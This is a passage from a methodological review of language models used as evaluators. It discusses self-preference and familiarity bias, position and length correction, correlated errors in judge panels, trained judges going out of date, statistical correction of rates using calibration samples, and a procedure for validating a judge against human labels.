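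Judges' preference for text from their own model family fits familiarity better. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability that the judge assigned to each word fragment of an answer. Fragments from the judge's own family were about twice as probable as those from other families. Adding this measure to their statistical model shrank the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because an answer can be both predictable and good. Żatuchin's review of earlier work also describes a 2024 experiment in which judges scored predictable text higher regardless of who wrote it.

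The label results fit recognition better, since familiarity can't explain why the same selection scores higher under a different label. Chae and colleagues also treat the unlabelled test as evidence against familiarity. Each model had selection habits, which let a simple program identify the selector 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, yet the judges didn't favour their own habitual choices. However, every model chose from the same ready-made sentences, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of familiar wording.

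Familiarity and recognition may each cause bias in different situations. Familiarity is the likelier cause when the author is hidden, as in most evaluations. Recognition matters more when a prompt reveals the author, for example by asking a model to improve "your previous answer". Bias can also arise without either cause if the judge and the writer share the same opinions about what makes a good answer, which could explain part of the medical results.

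### Why this could matter for novelty

If judges favour familiar text, they may be especially unreliable at judging novelty, because text that is familiar to a model may seem ordinary to people. For example, many models would suggest a phone alarm as a way to remember to water houseplants. A judge that favours what it would have written might then underrate a less common suggestion, such as weighing the pot on a kitchen scale. The same tendency could have contributed to judges' preference for machine-generated research questions over human-written ones.

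This is an inference, because none of these studies varied how familiar a text was to the judge and then compared the judge's novelty ratings with people's. The indirect evidence is mixed. Llama 3.3 gave higher novelty scores to stories whose wording was more predictable to it, whereas professional writers were more likely to find rare wording creative. But in short answers, predictability had almost no relation to what people found creative. In Chae and colleagues' unlabelled test, judges rated their own selections slightly lower for originality, although a second analysis didn't confirm this.

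Familiar wording also doesn't make an idea familiar. The kitchen-scale method is still unusual when a chatbot describes it in its usual polished prose, and the phone alarm is still ordinary in eccentric prose. A researcher could test the inference by writing each idea in both styles and asking people and model judges to rate its novelty. If the judges' ratings depended on the style while people's depended on the idea, familiar wording would be distorting the judges' ratings.

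## What panels, training and statistical correction can repair

Each of the usual remedies addresses a particular kind of error. Judging each pair in both orders removes a bias towards one position, panels reduce mistakes that their members don't share, and training can bring a judge's priorities closer to those of a group of people. Statistical correction adjusts the overall rate calculated from the verdicts without changing individual verdicts. Literature searches and purpose-built novelty checkers are meant to fill gaps in a judge's knowledge, with the mixed results described earlier.

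### Judging both orders

Suppose a judge chooses answer A 64% of the time when A comes first and 44% of the time when it comes second. If the bias towards the first position is equally strong for both answers, it adds 10 points in one order and subtracts 10 in the other, so averaging the two rates removes it and gives 54%. This takes two calls per pair instead of one.

Averaging doesn't show which response people prefer in the pairs where the verdict flips. Suppose the verdict is stable on 70 of 100 pairs, with A winning 49 of them, and flips on the other 30. A's win rate is 64% if each flipped pair counts as half a win, and 70% if those pairs are dropped. People might choose A on 10 of the 30 or on 25, and the researcher can't tell which from the judge's verdicts.

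Other biases can also remain after the order of the answers is swapped. In *Language Model Council* (2024), 20 models judged one another's answers, and the average judge followed position rather than content on about half of the pairs. Keeping only the verdicts that stayed the same after a swap eliminated position bias by definition. But measured length bias fell only from 0.50 to 0.32, and self-preference rose from 0.03 to 0.07.

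Correcting for length is riskier than correcting for order, because people may care about length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that a length correction helped on LLMBar, where length is misleading. On a set of summaries whose length correlated with people's quality scores at 0.79, the correction made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. It also slightly hurt the judge's performance on a third dataset, though the reference rankings there came from GPT-4.

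### Panels and shared mistakes

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. But real judges tend to fail on the same items. The beta-binomial model allows for this by giving each item its own probability *q* that a judge gets it right, which is near 1 for easy items and near 0 for misleading ones. The model assumes that judges vote independently once *q* is fixed.

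For average accuracy *p* and error correlation ρ, the probability *q* that a judge is right on a given item follows a beta distribution with parameters *ps* and (1 − *p*)*s*, where *s* = 1/ρ − 1. A majority of three judges is right with probability 3E[*q*²] − 2E[*q*³], where E is the average over items. With *p* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, E[*q*²] is 0.595 and E[*q*³] is 0.5355, so the majority is right 71.4% of the time.

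| Error correlation | Accuracy of three 70% judges |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% |
| 0.25 | 73.8% |
| 0.5 | 71.4% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% |

Adding more judges hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, the majority vote of an unlimited number of judges would be right only about 73% of the time, because it would be wrong on every item where *q* is below one half.

In their July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues built panels by sampling one judge several times. The correlations they measured for the MiniMax and Qwen3 models, given earlier, correspond to the bottom two rows. On PandaLM, estimates of a panel's accuracy were typically off by 9.3 points with the formula that assumes independent votes and by 0.4 points with the beta-binomial model.

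Their example of Qwen3-1.7B, which gained about two points on LLMBar with five votes, is a poor illustration of a panel falling short of the gain expected from independent votes. The judge started below 50%, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. The rise was eight pairs out of 419. It may come from the higher temperature used for the panels, since the single-vote figure matches the one from the main test, which used a lower temperature.

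Models in a mixed panel should share fewer mistakes, but Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also fell short of what independent votes would achieve. Kohli (2026) measured this shortfall in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. 100 people labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct.

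The study converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

With *k* = 9 judges and φ = 0.39, this gives 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would almost never happen even once if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

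Kohli also compared the panel with its best member:

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence relations, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

More elaborate voting rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, except for one method that helped on one test and hurt on another.

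Comparing a panel with the best judge is a little unfair, because a developer needs human labels to find out which judge is best. On the first test, the panel scored 4.5 points above the nine judges' average of 67.5%, which is the expected score of a judge picked at random. A panel is therefore a reasonable way to guard against picking a poor judge when no labels are available. If a developer has labels, using the best judge alone is usually cheaper and at least as accurate.

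None of these four tests uses labels showing which response people prefer. The nearest evidence is the advert study, where a majority vote of eight models matched people about as often as the best single model. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) also found no clear case in which a larger pool of judges was more consistent than one judge. A panel may cancel out self-preference if each member favours a different model, but not a bias toward machine-written text that all its members share.

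Some systems have judges debate before they vote. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges rebut each other for up to three rounds on LLMBar. Accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict when Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, but by at most 5 points when the two judges were similar. The weaker judge may just have deferred to the stronger one. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7%, about the same as GLM-5.1 alone (90.0%). The program also recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for A and didn't log how often this happened, so some of the gain could come from correcting format errors.

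### Training on human comparisons

Training can help when a judge detects the same qualities as people but weighs them differently. A reward model gives each response a score *r*, and the usual training method assumes that people prefer A to B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). It adjusts the model to make the choices people made more probable. Judges that write explanations are often trained instead to imitate a stronger model's judgements, using those that reach the right verdict.

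Training can greatly improve a judge on the kind of data it was trained on. Small models trained on votes from a Reddit forum predicted that forum's votes better than much larger models without that training, and a small model trained on advert placements learned to predict when people would call a tie. But each judge learned how one group of people judged one task, and the Reddit-trained story judge did little better than chance on most other writing tests.

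A trained judge can also go out of date. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained three models with three methods to compare answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions. It trained some judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models, and others on answers from stronger, mostly newer ones.

In mathematics, all nine judges trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. That drop could mean only that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, so a fairer comparison is with judges trained on stronger models' answers, which scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on the same answers. All the judges also lost some accuracy on questions they hadn't seen in training. The labels record correctness, so the size of the loss for human preference is unknown, but a judge of style could plausibly lose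 accuracy in the same way as models' prose changes.

Training a model to judge doesn't guarantee that it will judge better than a general model. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-GRM-27B, trained for judging, scored 56.5% on JudgeBench, while the general model Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.7% with about a quarter of the parameters. Most of the specialised judges in that comparison also had position bias.

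One trained judge may also fail to catch another's errors if the two share the same tastes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used small judges to reward a model for its stories, and a larger judge from the same model family, trained on Reddit story votes, to measure the improvement. The paper warns that part of this improvement could come from tastes the judges share rather than from anything readers would like. The stories also became more alike in style, which is a bad sign for training models to write novel fiction.

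### Correcting a rate when the judge's errors are known

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a system's ideas people would call novel. The judge's sensitivity is the share of truly novel ideas that it calls novel, and its specificity is the share of the others that it rejects. The judge calls an idea novel either correctly or by mistake, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

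Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 labels 60% of ideas novel, the corrected estimate of the share that are novel is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. Out of 100 ideas, the judge approves 45 of the 50 novel ones and 15 of the 50 others, which adds up to the observed 60%. The same formula works for win rates if "novel" is replaced with "people prefer system X".

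The formula dates from work on medical tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2026, apply it to LLM judges and add a margin of error. Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a calibration sample, a set of items with both human and machine labels. For true rate θ, observed rate *p*, sensitivity *q*₁ and specificity *q*₀, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

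[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²,

where the judge labels *n* new items, and the calibration sample contains *m*₁ novel items and *m*₀ others.

In the example, suppose the judge labels 1,000 ideas and the calibration sample has 100 of each kind. The uncorrected result would be 60%, give or take 3 points, which excludes the true 50%. The corrected result would be 50%, give or take 10 points. If the judge labeled a million more ideas, the margin would shrink only to about 9 points, because the calibration sample would stay the same size.

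If the developer had instead asked people to label 200 of the system's ideas and ignored the judge, the margin would have been 7 points. By the same reasoning, if the true rate is 50%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity has to be right more than 85% of the time for this correction to give a smaller margin than using the same number of labels directly on the system's ideas. If the true rate is 20% or 80%, the judge has to be right about 89% of the time.

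Lee and colleagues estimated these rates for seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes. None was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough. The correction removed most of the bias from the win rates of six early chat models on Chatbot Arena, but the resulting 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

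The corrected estimate stays accurate when the calibration sample has a larger share of novel ideas than the new set, a common mismatch, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. The correction fails if those rates differ between the systems being compared. Suppose half the ideas from each of two systems are novel and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 for system X and 0.5 for system Y, perhaps because Y's dull ideas are better written. The judge then approves 60% of X's ideas and 70% of Y's. Applying X's error rates to both gives estimates of 50% for X and 67% for Y, so the correction widens a false gap from 10 points to 17.

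Lee and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for features such as length. They estimate the error rates separately for short and long responses, correct each group and then average the results. This requires enough human labels in every group.

Prediction-powered inference instead corrects the judge's approval rate directly, without estimating its error rates. For example, a judge might approve 60% of a system's ideas. On a random sample of the system's ideas that people have also labelled, the judge approves 62% and people approve 51%. Subtracting the 11-point difference from 60% gives an estimate of 49%. Each system needs its own labelled sample, but the correction then works even if the judge makes different errors on different systems.

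*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a way to get more from a small labelled sample. The method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the combination of true rate, sensitivity and specificity that best fits all the human and machine labels, while limiting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. If a judge caught 18 of 20 unsafe answers in the labelled sample, for example, the method would allow only detection rates between about 78% and 94%.

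The constraints reduce random error in the estimates but can bias them slightly. This trade-off is usually worthwhile with few labels, but with many labels the ordinary methods already have little random error. On tests of toxic comments and unsafe answers, the constraints lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and treating each group separately lowered it by up to about 30%. Since squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the largest gains are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 40% more labels. The method handles only yes/no labels, and Shen and colleagues didn't test it on preference or novelty.

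### Judges that approve too readily

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had fourteen models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by school pupils, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Most of the models approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Raw agreement hides this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that approves 96% of the valid feedback and rejects 25% of the invalid feedback would agree with people about 91% of the time, while a judge that approved everything would agree 92.5% of the time.

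Majority voting only partly helped, because most judges often approved the same bad feedback. Jain and colleagues compared estimates of the share of valid feedback with human labels for six systems. The largest error was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge and 14.8 for a majority vote. Repairing badly formatted verdicts reduced the majority vote's largest error to 4.8 points. They also tried a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it. With the same repairs, its largest error was 2.8 points.

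The veto still caught only 31% of the invalid feedback. Its estimates were close mainly because it wrongly rejected about 4% of all the feedback and wrongly approved about 5%, so the errors nearly cancelled out. If a quarter of the feedback had been invalid, a veto with the same error rates on valid and invalid feedback would have overstated the valid share by about 14 points.

The team's other method is a regression on 196 approval rates, obtained by having every model judge every model's feedback. It estimates the 14 true rates and 28 error rates that best explain this data, using human labels for some systems to constrain the estimates. Without human labels, its largest error averaged 15.8 points. With labels for five of the six systems, the error on the remaining one averaged 1.2 points.

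That 1.2 is an average error, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six, so the two aren't directly comparable. The systems were also very similar, with five of the six between 92.8% and 95.4% valid. Guessing the median of the five labelled systems, without using a judge, would have missed the sixth by 1.8 points on average. The regression also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every system.

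No method of combining votes can detect errors that every judge misses, and about a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges. A corrected rate might still be accurate, but a teacher couldn't use it to identify which pieces of feedback to throw away.

### When a noisy judge is still useful

A developer who only wants to know which of two systems people prefer can tolerate many wrong verdicts if the errors are random. In the earlier example, a judge that is right on 70% of pairs reduces a system's measured win rate from 60% to 54%, so its lead over 50% shrinks from 10 points to 4. The number of comparisons needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so this judge requires about (10/4)², or roughly six, times as many comparisons as an error-free one.

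With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a comparison needs about 1,220 machine verdicts instead of 194 human ones. The machine judge is cheaper if each of its verdicts costs less than a sixth as much as a human one.

This holds only if the errors are equally common in both directions. A bias of more than 4 points towards the other system would reverse the result, and extra comparisons can't average it away. The developer can't rule out such a bias from the judge's verdicts alone, and has to compare some of them with human labels.

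### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how far a judge can reduce the need for human labels. They considered every method that gives an unbiased estimate from a small random sample of human labels and many machine labels. If the correlation between human and machine labels is *r*, the best such method makes each human label as informative as at most 1 / (1 − *r*²) human labels used alone, however many labels the judge supplies.

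The table applies both calculations to a judge with symmetric errors and a true win rate of 60%:

| Judge's accuracy | Win rate appears as | Comparisons needed if errors are random | Most that 100 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 25 times as many | 104 |
| 70% | 54% | 6 times as many | 118 |
| 85% | 57% | 2 times as many | 192 |
| 90% | 58% | 1.6 times as many | 271 |

A judge that is 70% accurate is therefore a cheap replacement for human labelers if the developer can assume that its errors are random, but it reduces the number of human labels needed by only about 15% if the developer has to measure its bias.

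The paper's main theorem is that if a judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the answers of the model it evaluates, *r*² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge marks 85% of answers correctly, with equal error rates on right and wrong answers. Out of 100 answers, the judge rejects 13.5 right ones and 8.5 wrong ones. Most of its rejections are mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how good the model is.

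Such a judge can even rank models backwards. For example, the judge might answer 84 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. One model gets those 84 right plus 6 more, and a better model gets the same 84 right plus 10 more. The judge marks an answer as correct when it matches its own, so on the other 16 questions it marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right. It therefore gives the first model 94 and the better one 90.

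The theorem would apply to pairwise preference only if a system's win rate were at least as high as the judge's agreement with people. This is uncommon, but the limit based on correlation still applies. When Dorner and colleagues calculated that limit for GPT-4's verdicts on six models in MT-Bench, the judge never doubled the value of the human labels, though it came close for some models. Larger gains are possible when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the evaluated model is weak. There is little reason to expect such gains for novelty, because the best judges still disagree with experts and with themselves.

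### Checking a judge before relying on it

These results suggest a short procedure for a developer who plans to use a judge:

1. Write down what the judge has to predict. For preference, that means whose preference, and for novelty, the comparison set. Decide in advance how to count ties.
2. Ask at least three people to label a random sample of responses from every system in the comparison, and score the judge against the same kind of label as a held-out person. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) did a small check of this kind, with three people judging 60 answers from each of two advice forums. On the engineering forum, the judge agreed with people 62% to 78% of the time, and they agreed with one another 69% of the time on average. With 60 items, each figure is uncertain by about 12 points, and 200 items would halve that.
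3. Run the exact prompt in both orders, and repeat some calls unchanged. Record the flips, the changes between identical calls and the unreadable outputs, along with what the program did with them.
4. Compare the judge's error rates between systems, and between short and long responses. With 100 items behind it, a specificity of 70% is uncertain by about 9 points, so a check of this size will find only large differences.
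5. Choose the remedy to fit the errors. If they look random and similar across systems, collect more verdicts or correct the rates. If they differ between systems, use each system's own labelled sample. If the judge has to pick individual winners, such as which hypothesis to test, corrected rates don't help, and its accuracy on close pairs has to be good enough by itself.
6. Test the finished procedure on human labels that played no part in choosing the judge, the prompt or the correction. Repeat the test when the judge's version, the systems or the task changes.
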